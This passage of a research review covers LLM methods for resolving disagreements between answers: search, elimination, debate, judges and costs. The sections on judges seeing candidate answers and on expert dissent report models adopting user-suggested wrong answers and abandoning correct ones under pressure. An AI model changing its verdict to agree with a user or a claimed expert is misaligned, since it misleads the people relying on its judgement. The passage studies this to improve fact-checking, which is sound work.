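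The measure also covers only the next search, a weakness that *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) points out. Searching for the name of the bridge that took the record from the Norra Bridge has an expected gain of zero, because the name alone reveals nothing about the year. But with the name, the program can look up the opening date and settle the dispute. A program that always chose the search with the highest immediate gain might never find the name.

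### Keeping both answers in view

A model that starts from one answer tends to look for evidence that supports that answer. Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave eleven models a puzzle from human psychology. The player proposes sets of three numbers, learns whether each set fits a hidden rule and then guesses the rule. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of sets that might prove it wrong. With instructions that psychologists had designed to counter this habit in people, the models discovered 56% of the rules, up from 42%.

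A wrong answer suggested by the user can make a model less likely to find the evidence against it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, built small fictional worlds of 19 to 29 short documents, so that models couldn't answer from memory. In one experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer before the search began. Accuracy fell by 43.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 42 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models also retrieved the opposing evidence far less often, which suggests that the wrong answer had shaped their queries. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell by 15 points even though it retrieved the opposing evidence as often as before, and Claude Opus 5's accuracy did not fall.

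The order of the results also mattered. Xiao and Yu gave the models a results page with one document for the right answer and one for the wrong answer, and swapped their positions. With the wrong document first, nine of the ten models adopted the wrong answer 8 to 66 points more often. When the models received the full text of all the evidence at once, the order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. The two conditions differed in other ways, but the result favours giving a judge the passages for both answers together instead of letting it open search results one by one.

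Biased searches don't always lead to biased verdicts. In an experiment with the older model Llama 3.1, *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) found that slanted prompts changed about half of the documents retrieved but shifted the final verdicts by at most 4%. This may be because many pages support the same verdict on a well-documented claim, so it matters little which ones the search finds.

Finding a page that separates the competing answers helps more than retrieving more pages. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) took questions that models had answered wrongly from memory, put the wrong answer into the conversation and let the models search. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of correct documents retrieved by 8.6 points, but accuracy changed by only half a point, well within the margin of error. In a smaller test with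 about 25 questions per model, they put a short passage directly into the prompt. A decisive passage raised accuracy by 51 points for Qwen3.5 and 22 for Nemotron compared with a neutral one. When searching, a model has to open the page containing such a passage to use it, and may still misread it.

### Eliminating answers with VeriHarness

*VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a checking system built around the points on which several answers differ. A model attempts each office task ten times, producing ten versions of a report, spreadsheet or other file. The same model then checks the versions, using the source files and tools for searching documents and running calculations. It doesn't see the correct answers or the grading criteria.

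One copy of the model, the *disagreement resolver*, compares the versions and lists the claims on which they differ. If nine versions include a figure and the tenth leaves it out, the claim counts as disputed. The resolver traces each candidate answer to its source and looks for the check that would best distinguish the candidates. Zhang and colleagues define the best check as the one with the highest expected information gain, but the model judges the gain by reasoning instead of calculating it.

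Each piece of evidence, e, then reduces the set of candidate answers, V:

V ← {v ∈ V : v is consistent with e}

The resolver removes every candidate answer that the evidence contradicts. It closes the claim when the evidence settles it, and stops checking when more checks are unlikely to change the outcome. If all the candidates turn out to be wrong, the resolver records a new answer only when the evidence establishes one, and otherwise leaves the claim open.

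The system keeps the number of versions that give an answer separate from the probability that the answer is right, because most of the versions can be wrong. In the paper's example, the task is to report a company's revenue for the 2025 financial year from its final financial report. Two versions give 100 million, which they took from a draft, and a third gives 120 million from the final report. All three label the figure as US dollars.

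The resolver needs to determine which document to trust. Rereading them wouldn't help, because the draft would still contain 100 million and the final report 120 million, whichever figure was right. The resolver instead checks the version history, finds that the final report replaced the draft, and eliminates 100 million.

The currency is also wrong, but the versions all agree on it. A second copy of the model, the *consensus challenger*, therefore tests the agreed claims. It has no rival answer to compare, so it has to think of ways the shared answer could be wrong. It recalculates figures from the raw data, checks whether all the versions misread the same instruction, and looks for requirements they all missed. In the example, it checks the source file's metadata and finds that the figure is in euros.

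The resolver and the challenger work without seeing each other's notes. A third copy of the model then reviews both sets of findings and may accept them, overturn them or leave them unresolved. It selects the version with the fewest important errors, lists the corrections with evidence for each, and makes them. If a claim is still unresolved, the finished document presents both readings where the format allows. In the example, the corrected report gives revenue of 120 million euros, whereas a majority vote would have given 100 million dollars, with both the amount and the currency wrong.

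Zhang and colleagues tested the system on five sets of office tasks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8. The table compares the average score of a single attempt with the score of the corrected version.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Gemini: one attempt | Gemini: VeriHarness | Opus: one attempt | Opus: VeriHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law, consulting | 48.1 | 54.8 | 35.8 | 47.5 |
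| Workspace-Bench Lite | Tasks across many files | 56.5 | 65.4 | 60.5 | 67.3 |
| WorkBuddy Bench | Code, office and web | 73.2 | 78.2 | 79.0 | 83.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Business spreadsheets | 27.3 | 32.2 | 30.1 | 34.3 |
| JobBench | 35 white-collar occupations | 30.9 | 36.2 | 42.8 | 47.6 |
| Average | | 47.2 | 53.4 | 49.6 | 56.1 |

Some of the gain comes from choosing a better version and some from correcting it. Choosing without correcting raised the averages to 51.6 for Gemini and 53.7 for Opus, while majority voting over the same ten versions reached 47.5 and 50.4. A simpler verifier with the same files and tools, but without the separate steps or the checking instructions, reached 49.4 and 51.6, which is about half of the gain. Access to evidence and a procedure for using it both appear to help.

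Language models graded several benchmarks, and on Workspace-Bench Lite the grader was Opus 4.8 itself. But the gains don't depend entirely on such graders. SpreadsheetBench 2 compares each finished spreadsheet with a reference copy cell by cell, and scores on it rose by 4.9 points for Gemini and 4.2 for Opus.

The system helped more when the candidate answers disagreed. Zhang and colleagues divided the APEX-Agents tasks by whether Opus's ten versions gave the same answer. The system's choice scored 6.1 points above the average version when the answers differed, but only 0.6 points above when they agreed. Corrections can still improve unanimous answers, and the challenger's findings matter in those cases. Opus averaged 54.3 across the five benchmarks with the resolver alone, 52.6 with the challenger alone, and 56.1 with both.

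### What the ten versions agreed on

The paper also measured how often agreement and disagreement indicated the truth, using 1,692 claims from Opus's work on APEX-Agents. Each claim corresponded to one item in the benchmark's grading criteria, such as a number the answer should contain. Opus recorded what each of its ten versions gave for that item, and the benchmark's grades showed which answers were right.

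The versions agreed on 917 claims and differed on 775. They were wrong on 34% of the claims they agreed on. The candidate answers included a correct one for 74% of the disputed claims, but the most frequent answer was correct for only 47%.

Choosing perfectly among the candidates could raise accuracy on disputed claims from the 47% achieved by a majority vote to at most 74%. On the remaining 26%, every candidate was wrong, so it is important that a resolver can also record a new answer or leave the claim open. Agreed claims were also a large source of error. By the paper's percentages, roughly 310 agreed values were wrong, compared with about 410 disputed claims on which the most frequent answer was wrong. More than two in five of a majority vote's errors would be on claims where the models agreed.

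These rates come from hard professional tasks, on which a single attempt by Opus scored only 35.8. The 34% may also include items that all ten versions left out, because the analysis counts an omission as an answer. Simple questions about well-known people or places should produce far fewer shared mistakes.

The challenger caught only some of the shared errors, but it never rejected a correct claim that the versions agreed on. In about 70% of the cases where it upheld a wrong answer, it had checked a correct earlier step and missed the error in a later one. To help it find errors, Zhang and colleagues gave the system 18 short guides to common mistakes and ways to check for them. Removing the guides lowered Opus's average from 56.1 to 53.8. When they let the model improve the guides by studying its own failures, scores on new tasks rose by another 6.8 points on APEX-Agents and 3.7 on SpreadsheetBench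 2. One lesson the model added was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation merely because it matches the answer all the versions share.

VeriHarness compares repeated runs of one model on workplace files, with no internet access, so it doesn't test whether its method can settle disputes between different models on the open web. Different models might share fewer errors than ten runs of the same model, which would make agreement more trustworthy and disputes more likely to contain a correct answer. But the evidence on the web is likely to be worse. A company's files may include a version history that shows which report is final, and the task may name the report to use, but there is usually no similar guide to which of two websites has the right birth year for Lindqvist.

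### Debating with new evidence

Models can also look up evidence while they argue. Earlier debate systems either gave the models no documents or fetched them once, before the debate. *Tool-MAD* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) lets the debaters search again in every round, so an objection can lead to a new query.

Tool-MAD has two debaters that run on the same language model, but one searches a collection of Wikipedia articles and the other searches the live web. In the first round, each debater writes a query for the claim, retrieves three documents and gives one of the three usual verdicts. In later rounds, each reads the other's previous answer, decides whether to change its query, retrieves documents again and revises its answer.

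The system scores each answer in two ways. *Faithfulness* is the share of the answer's statements that follow from the retrieved documents. *Answer relevance* measures whether the answer addresses the claim. A model writes questions the answer might be responding to, and the system calculates relevance from how similar they are to the original. The debate ends early if both debaters give the same verdict and both score above 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.8 for relevance. If that hasn't happened after three rounds, a judge reads the claim, the whole debate and the average scores, and gives a verdict.

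In one case, the claim concerned the ownership of the *Trinidad and Tobago Guardian* newspaper. The first search, for its ownership history, returned only part of the answer. A later search for the relationship between two companies, Guardian Media Limited and ANSA McAL, returned documents that described the chain of ownership. In another case, a search on the baseball player Mel Ott returned single-season statistics, which weren't enough to check a career total. A debater then searched for his career runs batted in and found the total, 1,860.

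Jeong and colleagues tested the system on 200 claims from each of four fact-checking datasets, including AVeriTeC. The table gives average accuracy across the four datasets.

| Method | When it retrieves evidence | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Never | 47.0 | 58.4 |
| Single agent (ReAct) | While reasoning | 44.0 | 56.4 |
| Debate (MAD) | Never | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| Debate (MADKE) | Once, before the debate | 68.0 | 56.5 |
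| Debate (Tool-MAD) | Every round | 71.0 | 74.0 |

With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD also did better than two stronger models working alone, GPT-4o at 58.9% and DeepSeek-R1 at 66.1%. The stronger models had no search, so this comparison shows the value of evidence more than the value of debate. The closest competing method is MADKE. With GPT-4o-mini, Tool-MAD's lead over it ranged from 1 point on FEVER, a dataset of claims based on Wikipedia, to 5.5 points on FEVEROUS, a harder dataset of the same kind. Each test used 200 claims, so those leads are 2 and 11 claims. The 95% confidence interval for Tool-MAD's 73% on FEVER runs from 67% to 79%, so the smaller lead could easily be chance. With Llama, the average lead was 17.5 points, but MADKE did slightly worse than the model with no evidence, so it is a weak baseline there.

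Most of Tool-MAD's advantage seems to come from giving the two debaters different sources. With GPT-4o-mini, average accuracy was about 63% when both searched Wikipedia or both searched the web, and 71% when one searched each. Rewriting the queries had only a modest effect in Jeong and colleagues' own test, although they call it crucial. Compared with repeating the original query in every round, it added 2 points on FEVER, 2.5 on FEVEROUS, 1 on AVeriTeC and nothing on the fourth dataset, FAVIQ. On FEVER, accuracy rose until the third round of debate and dipped slightly in the fourth.

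The faithfulness score doesn't measure whether the documents are correct, so a debater that accurately repeats a mistaken web page gets full marks. The reference answers can also be out of date. One claim about the Fort Myers police chief had no reference time. The web debater rejected it after finding that the chief had recently died, but the dataset's label came from a time when the claim was still true.

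Both Tool-MAD debaters run on the same model. *Claim Verification with Adversarial Reasoning and Planning* (Lo, Shalin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a dispute between different models. In its system, CARP, one team looks for reasons to support a claim and the other for reasons to refute it. Each team can mix models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The teams read each other's arguments and may change their positions, and a moderator gives the verdict. The documents come from a search in which each new query builds on the results of earlier ones.

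Removing the opposing teams from a version of CARP that used two small open models lowered its score by 1.5 to 3.2 points. With retrieved evidence, teams that mixed the two models scored about half a point to two points higher than the same system using only the better model. Without evidence, mixed teams scored lower than the better model on every test, apparently because the moderator tended to reject a claim when the models disagreed and nothing could settle the disagreement. CARP assigns each team a side and has no verdict for insufficient evidence. A program for settling disputes could instead have each model defend its own answer, but Lo and colleagues didn't test that.

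### New queries and a rule for stopping

Debate helps a search mainly by producing new queries. If a debater reads that a rival has confused two companies, or has used a season's total instead of a career's, it can use that to choose its next search. Elimination depends on coming up with a good check. VeriHarness relies on the model's judgement and a library of guides to choose one, but neither helps much if the verifier fails to detect that the two answers refer to different things.

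Elimination has the better stopping rule. It ends when the evidence has ruled out every answer but one, which is very close to the definition of a settled claim, or when no remaining check seems likely to change the outcome, which leaves the claim open. Tool-MAD stops when its debaters agree and their scores are high enough, but two copies of one model can agree even when the evidence doesn't exclude the other answer. If the debaters still disagree after three rounds, the judge must give a verdict, which can be that there isn't enough information.

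A search needs a rule for when to stop, because models don't reliably stop by themselves. Pagadala and colleagues put the decisive passage in Nemotron's prompt, but in 19 of 51 runs the model still used up its whole search allowance and returned no answer.

Eliminating an answer is risky when a source may be wrong. If the biographical dictionary gives Lindqvist's birth year as 1902 and is right nine times in ten, the odds in favour of 1902 are 9 to 1. A program that then eliminated 1904 would be wrong one time in ten. If a second, independent source of equal reliability agreed, the odds would rise to 81 to 1. If it gave 1904, the odds would return to even, and the program would need to find out why the sources differ. On the web, it is therefore safer to lower an answer's probability with each piece of evidence against it and eliminate it only when the odds against it pass a preset limit.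 A final report that has replaced a draft can justify eliminating an answer at once.

The two methods' results aren't directly comparable, because VeriHarness corrects office documents and Tool-MAD labels single claims. A program could combine the methods, using elimination as the main procedure and adding a round of debate when elimination leaves more than one answer. For the Norra Bridge, the first search might find a list of the county's bridges that eliminates 1956. If it didn't, each model could read the other's argument and suggest one more query, perhaps after noticing that one answer counted railway bridges and the other didn't. If those searches didn't eliminate either year, the program would report the claim as unresolved and attach the passages it had found for each year.

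## How verdicts go wrong after the evidence is found

The search may find a page that settles the Norra Bridge dispute, such as a list of the county's bridges with their opening dates, and the judge may still return "not enough information". Searching again won't help in that case. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, followed the evidence through each step of a fact-checking program to find out how often this happens.

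### Four operations

They divide the work into four operations: *retrieval*, *search control*, *selection* and *judgement*. Search control means deciding what to ask and whether to search again, and selection means choosing which passages go into the evidence packet.

Their invented example is the claim that the founder of Acme was born in France. Establishing this takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Any one of the four operations can fail while the others work.

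| Operation | How it could fail on the Acme claim |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | The program asks which country Alder is in, but the search engine misses the passage. |
| Search control | The program finds the two passages about Mira and stops without asking where Alder is. |
| Selection | The program finds all three passages but leaves out the one about Alder, which shares only the word "France" with the claim. |
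| Judgement | The judge reads all three and returns "not enough information" because no single passage gives the founder's country of birth. |

If a second model had answered that the founder was born in Germany, each of these failures could leave the dispute open. The user would see the same verdict every time, but the repair would be a better search engine, a follow-up query, a different packet or a different judge, depending on the failure.

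### When one search is enough

Pavlíček and colleagues used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The program ran on Qwen 3.5 9B, a small open model, and the judge read at most eight passages per claim.

To separate finding evidence from using it, the study checked every claim against a small collection and a full one. The small collections contained only passages that the datasets' annotators had marked as evidence: 46 for FEVER, 52 for FEVER 2.0, and between one and ten for each AVeriTeC claim. The full collections contained 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia and, for the AVeriTeC claims, 55 million passages from archived web pages.

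The standard method was a single *hybrid* search, which merges a list of passages that share words with the claim and a list of passages with a similar meaning. A passage's score is the sum of 1/(60 + r) over the lists it appears in, where r is its rank in each list, so a passage ranked 20th in both lists scores higher than one ranked first in only one. Another model then reorders the merged list by relevance to the claim.

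The small stores were designed so that almost any search would find the evidence, and this one search put the complete evidence in the packet for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The program still gave 78 wrong verdicts, 62 of them on claims that had evidence. In 56 of those 62 cases, the judge had all the evidence.

The most common mistake was abstaining. The program returned "not enough information" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and the packet was complete for 33 of them. The judge abstained on 15 of those 33. On the other 18, it returned a different verdict, which the program's checks overturned.

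### Rules that overturn the judge

These checks, called *validation rules*, replace a verdict with "not enough information" if the judge's reply doesn't support it. The table shows their effect on all 293 verdicts in the small stores.

| Rule | Requirement | Verdicts replaced | Right verdicts lost | Wrong verdicts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | The judge marked at least one passage as pointing the same way as the verdict | 9 | 3 | 1 |
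| Attribution | If the claim reports what someone said, a second model call confirms the speaker, statement and time | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Conflict | The judge returns "conflicting evidence" exactly when it marked passages on both sides | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Coverage | For "supported", the evidence covers everything in the claim | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The packet included a sentence that describes the holiday as honouring those contributions. The judge concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Since no passage supported the claim, the stance rule changed the verdict to "not enough information".

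On five of the 33 claims, the judge's verdict contradicted its own marks on the passages. The rule correctly rejected these verdicts, but it could only abstain. Taking the verdict from the marks instead would have given the correct answer on all five. Larger models make the same mistake. When Pavlíček and colleagues gave identical packets to ten judges from eight model families, eight of the ten contradicted themselves, 27 times in all, and the marks pointed to the right verdict in 19 of those cases.

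The attribution rule did the most damage because a list of reporting words triggered it. It applied to a claim about the first coronavirus case that Milwaukee County "had been declared" to have by a certain date, although the claim quoted nobody. It also applied to "35% of revenue goes to states", apparently because it matched "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules together reduced correct verdicts from 71 to 65 out of 100. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66. On the Wikipedia claims, the rules made almost no difference overall.

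Pavlíček and colleagues accept that the word list is a fixable fault, and they don't recommend removing validation, because a verdict without a supporting passage is of little use to a reader. But each rule has its own error rate, so a program should save the judge's verdict before applying the rules. Otherwise, a bad rule can make the judge look overcautious.

The judge's own 15 abstentions seem to come from a strict standard of proof. It did not take a film's description as science fiction to prove that the film wasn't horror, which is defensible. On other claims, it abstained rather than divide one stated number by another to check a percentage, or treat a story's origin on a satirical website as refuting it. These explanations are tentative because Claude proposed the categories and no independent reader checked them. A disputed claim may be easier for such a judge, because if it had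 to choose between science fiction and horror, it would have a passage supporting only one answer.

### More searching didn't recover the loss

The accuracy of a single search fell by 19 points on FEVER, 17 on FEVER 2.0 and 29 on AVeriTeC when it was run against the full collections. Pavlíček and colleagues compared single search with methods that can search again. The *gate* has the model check whether the packet is missing anything and allows two follow-up searches. The *question ledger* writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each and follows up on the ones still open. The *dependency controller* uses one answer to form the next question, so it has to identify Mira before looking up where she was born. The *tool agent* chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

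This table combines the three datasets. Model calls are averages per claim, and correct verdicts are out of 293.

| Method | Calls, small stores | Correct, small stores | Calls, full collections | Correct, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 1.1 | 215 | 1.0 | 151 |
| Gate | 2.4 | 210 | 2.4 | 151 |
| Question ledger | 4.5 | 210 | 4.6 | 153 |
| Dependency controller | 8.7 | 160 | Not run | Not run |
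| Tool agent | 6.0 | 207 | 9.3 | 156 |

The small differences in the last column mean little. When Pavlíček and colleagues repeated the single search on the full collections, the judge changed its verdict on 32 of the 293 claims, although its input had changed for only one. In a later run with steadier conditions, the gate gained one to four points on each dataset but used more than twice as many calls. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54% of the time and the single search 56%, although the agent used almost nine calls per claim. The dependency controller did badly, partly because the small model often failed to produce its plans and answers in the required format.

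The single search did not deliver complete evidence for 19 Wikipedia claims, even though the collection contained it, so a second search could have found more. But the gate and the ledger completed the evidence for at most three more claims per dataset. The agent found complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims, but when it selected what to pass to the judge, it kept the complete evidence for only 85.

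On Wikipedia, the single search got 101 of the 128 claims with evidence right in both the small and the full collections, so missing evidence doesn't explain the loss there. Almost the whole loss was on the 65 claims whose correct label was "not enough information", where right verdicts fell from 49 with the small collection to 14 with the full one. For most of those claims the small collection had nothing on the subject, so it was easy to abstain. The full Wikipedia has related pages, and the judge used them to reach a verdict instead of abstaining. Nobody checked whether good evidence supported those verdicts, so some of the "not enough information" labels could be wrong. The result is still worrying for disputes, because a judge with several pages about Lindqvist and none that gives her birth year might choose a year anyway.

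Better retrieval would probably help on AVeriTeC, but it is hard to say how much because the small stores contained the annotators' summaries of the evidence, while the full collections contained raw web pages. Every page the annotators cited was available for only 39 of 99 claims, and all the cited pages reached the packet for only six. Even on those 39 claims, right verdicts fell from 26 with the small stores to 13 with the full collections.

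These results come from one small model, and the researchers had used the 293 claims while developing the program. A stronger model might plan its searches better.

### A larger judge, or several

If the judge is the weak point, the obvious remedy is a better judge. In a companion study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) removed search and gave every judge the same packet of passages for each of 300 AVeriTeC claims. Most packets had eight passages, mixing the annotators' evidence with passages written for other claims.

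They also tested a *Tribunal*. Two models separately quote passages for or against the claim, and the program checks that the quotations are genuine. An auditor then decides what each quotation shows, without knowing who proposed it or which side it was meant to help. A fixed rule turns the accepted quotations into a verdict. If no quotations are accepted, the Tribunal abstains.

| Judge | Correct of 300 | Claims decided | Share of decisions correct |
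|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 186 | 203 | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 156 | 146 | 81% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 157 | 159 | 76% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 99 | 79 | 72% |
| Qwen 9B, majority of five readings | 196 | 212 | 77% |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 | 166 | 78% |

The larger judges did worse mainly because they accepted or rejected claims less often. For example, one claim named two men who had gone to prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. The 9B judge accepted the claim, as the annotators had, while the 27B judge and Gemma returned "not enough information". The larger models were following the instructions, which asked for evidence for the whole claim.

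This shows that a bigger model isn't automatically a better judge, and that instructions should specify how much a judge may infer. Larger judges may not be worse in general, though, because the researchers had developed the instructions on the 9B model and ran all the models in compressed form with reasoning switched off.

The Tribunal abstained on almost half the claims and almost never issued a "conflicting" verdict. It worked better as a second opinion. Replacing the 9B judge's verdicts with the Tribunal's, except where the Tribunal abstained, raised the total from 186 to 195. That was about the same as taking a majority of five readings, which used similar resources.

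The Tribunal's results depended most on the auditor. Changing its size altered the result on 19% to 20% of claims, compared with 8% to 10% for changing the size of the models that proposed quotations. Validation rules caused problems here too. The packet for the claim that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's GDP included three figures between 8% and 11%, and three single judges refuted the claim. Every version of the Tribunal abstained because one rule blocked numerical comparisons over a period that the claim didn't mention.

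### When the judge sees a candidate answer

In a dispute, unlike in ordinary fact-checking, the program has candidate answers before it has evidence, and a judge that sees one may adopt it without good reason. Besides their search experiments, Pagadala and colleagues tested this with fixed passages and no search, using four open models and 709 questions. They again put each model's own wrong answer into the conversation, with wording that ranged from a hesitant guess, to a plain "The answer is ...", to a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. Combining the wordings with different kinds of evidence produced 26,665 test cases.

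When the passages contained the right answer but the user confidently stated a wrong one, three of the four models repeated the wrong answer in 3% of responses or fewer. Nemotron repeated it in 27.5%, and its accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. When the user insisted, Nemotron's accuracy was 40%. Insistence also lowered gpt-oss's accuracy from 95% to 82%, but gpt-oss declined to answer more often than it accepted the wrong answer.

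The candidate was much more influential when the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. When the models answered, they gave the wrong candidate 82% of the time if it was stated confidently and 59% if it was stated hesitantly. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when it saw such passages without a candidate, but it adopted a confidently stated candidate on 160 of them. A judge that would have correctly left a dispute open can therefore settle it just because someone suggested an answer.

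Letting a model search only partly protects it from a wrong suggestion in the conversation. With such a suggestion present, the share of search runs that ended in the suggested answer rose from 2% to 10% for Qwen 3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron had not retrieved the page with the right answer in any of the runs where it adopted the suggestion.

The candidate answers in this study were the models' own earlier mistakes, so the results apply most directly when one of the disputing models also acts as judge. A separate judge might find another model's mistake less plausible, and seeing two rival answers might make a judge less likely to be swayed by either.

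### When the dissenter is an expert

The judge may also know who gave each answer. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) gave five older models 1,989 yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with an excerpt meant to determine the answer. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider, told it that another assistant disagreed, or told it that an assistant specialised in the field disagreed. The disagreeing assistant gave the opposite answer without reasons.

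GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its correct answers when the dissenter was anonymous and 16.9% when the dissenter was a specialist. Disagreement from a specialist lowered the accuracy of all five models by 1.9 to 16.1 points, even though every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

The reason is that a good judge has far more right answers to lose. If a is the share of first answers that are right, h the share of right answers the model changes, and b the share of wrong answers it changes, then

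change in accuracy = (1 − a)b − ah

so reconsidering helps only if b/h is greater than a/(1 − a). For a model that is right 90% of the time, that threshold is 9. In one test where the specialist also gave an argument, GPT-4o-mini started out right on 91.8% of questions. It corrected 70.0% of its errors but abandoned 27.7% of its right answers, and accuracy fell by

0.918 × 0.277 − 0.082 × 0.700 ≈ 0.197

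or almost 20 points. In the tests without arguments, Claude Opus 4.8, one of four newer models in a smaller run, was the only model to pass its threshold, and it hardly ever changed its answers.

The specialist label accounts for only part of the harm. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost accuracy because of the disagreement itself, and the label raised Gemini's accuracy by 2.4 points compared with anonymous dissent. In the cleanest test, the specialist and the anonymous dissenter gave the same two-sentence argument. The label made three models 4.4 to 5.6 points more likely to reverse their answers, and four newer models 2.0 points more likely on average. Tang and Lin used a description of expertise, but the name of a well-known model might have a similar effect on a judge.

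### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding who gave each answer is easy, and Tang and Lin tested its effect directly by comparing anonymous dissent with dissent attributed to a specialist. Anonymity usually makes reversals rarer, but disagreement itself still does harm. If the judge has to know the source, a warning can help. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the description of the specialist cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4%.

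A program can also hide the answers from the judge. It could give the judge the packet, ask what year Lindqvist was born, and then compare the reply with 1902 and 1904. Pagadala and colleagues' results support this, since Nemotron was 16 points more accurate with no candidate answer than after a confident wrong suggestion. The program can still use the answers to search for evidence that eliminates one.

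Another easy precaution is to reverse the order of the two answers and treat the dispute as open if the verdict changes. None of these studies tested that, although the companion study did shuffle the evidence. It compared the verdict from a single reading with the majority verdict from five readings of the same passages in different orders. On 8% of claims, one of these verdicts was right and the other was wrong.

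The evidence for requiring a quoted passage is mixed. Tang and Lin told models to change an answer only if the excerpt itself supported the change. When the dissenter gave no reasons, three models abandoned 76 right answers with this instruction, compared with 171 without it. The instruction helped much less when the dissenter gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards a wrong answer 20% of the time instead of 25%, and the other models showed no significant change.

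The Tribunal goes further by checking each quotation and hiding which side it came from. But every version did both, so Pavlíček and colleagues couldn't measure the effect of either step. A genuine quotation can also be irrelevant to the claim. When the researchers withheld the real evidence for the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, the packet still included a passage about an unrelated story from a prank website called React 365. Both proposers quoted it against the claim, the program confirmed that the quotation was genuine, and the 9B auditor accepted it, so the Tribunal returned "refuted". The Tribunal abstained when it used a 27B auditor instead.

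## What it costs to settle a disagreement, and why well-documented facts are cheap

Rereading the evidence in several orders or adding an auditor takes more model calls, but each call costs only a few cents. Most of the money pays people to check the claims that the program leaves unresolved.

### The bill for 1,000 claims

The cost has four parts: comparing the answers, searching, judging the evidence, and passing unresolved claims to a person. For N claims,

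C = N × c + N × d × (s + j) + N × d × u × h

Here c is the cost of comparing the answers on one claim, and d is the share of claims in dispute. For each disputed claim, searching costs s and judging costs j. The program fails to settle a share u of the disputed claims, and a person must check each of those at a cost of h.

Suppose models disagree on 230 of 1,000 claims. That 23% rate is how often verdicts in the Lenz study were two or more labels apart. If the program can't settle 30% of those disputes, people have to check 69 claims. At $7.50 per claim, the cost of a human check in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), that comes to about $518, compared with $7,500 for checking all 1,000 by hand.

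Machine costs depend on prices and on how much text the models read. Model providers charge by the *token*, a word or part of a word. In a mid-2026 price list in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (2026), OpenAI's web search costs $10 per 1,000 searches. GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model, costs $2.50 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The example bases the judge's workload on an average from *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (2026), a system that checks claims with images. The other workloads are rough guesses.

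| Step | Claims | Work per claim | Cost per claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing answers | 1,000 | 1,000 tokens read, 200 written | $0.0055 | $5.50 |
| Searching | 230 | Two searches | $0.02 | $4.60 |
| Judging | 230 | 11,000 tokens read, 1,150 written | $0.045 | $10.29 |
| Human check | 69 | One check | $7.50 | $517.50 |
| Total | | | | $537.89 |

Human checks account for 96% of the total cost. Switching to Google's search and its cheaper Gemini 3 Flash model, at the prices in the same list, would cut machine costs from $20.39 to $3.88 but the total by only 3%. Each additional percentage point of unresolved disputes adds $17.25, nearly as much as all the machine work. If the program left half the disputes unresolved instead of 30%, the human checks would cost $862.50.

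The bill leaves out the fee that some services charge to fetch the full text of a web page. At the $0.006 per page given in *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC*, fetching eight pages for each disputed claim would add about $11, although free tools can do the same job. The bill also leaves out the cost of getting the models' answers in the first place. Buying answers to 1,000 questions from two models with web search would cost about $65 at the price list's estimate for GPT-5.4.

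Most of the saving over checking every claim by hand, $5,775, comes from skipping the claims the models agree on, although some of those will be wrong. Search and judging cost about $15 and save a further $1,207.50 by settling 161 disputes.

That saving is only real if the verdicts are right. A judge that always guessed would leave nothing unresolved and have no human checks to pay for. A fuller formula would add the cost of mistakes:

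N × d × (1 − u) × e × m

where e is the share of settled claims with the wrong verdict and m is what each mistake costs the user. If 10% of the 161 settled claims were wrong, the mistakes would cost more than the human checks as soon as m passed about $32. For a pub quiz that is unlikely, but a wrong drug dose could cost far more.

### Why the first search is usually enough

A disagreement about a well-documented fact takes little effort to settle because a person rarely has to review it. Many pages give the date Amundsen reached the South Pole, so the first query usually finds one. The judge then only has to match the year in the passage to one of the two answers, without calculating anything or combining sources.

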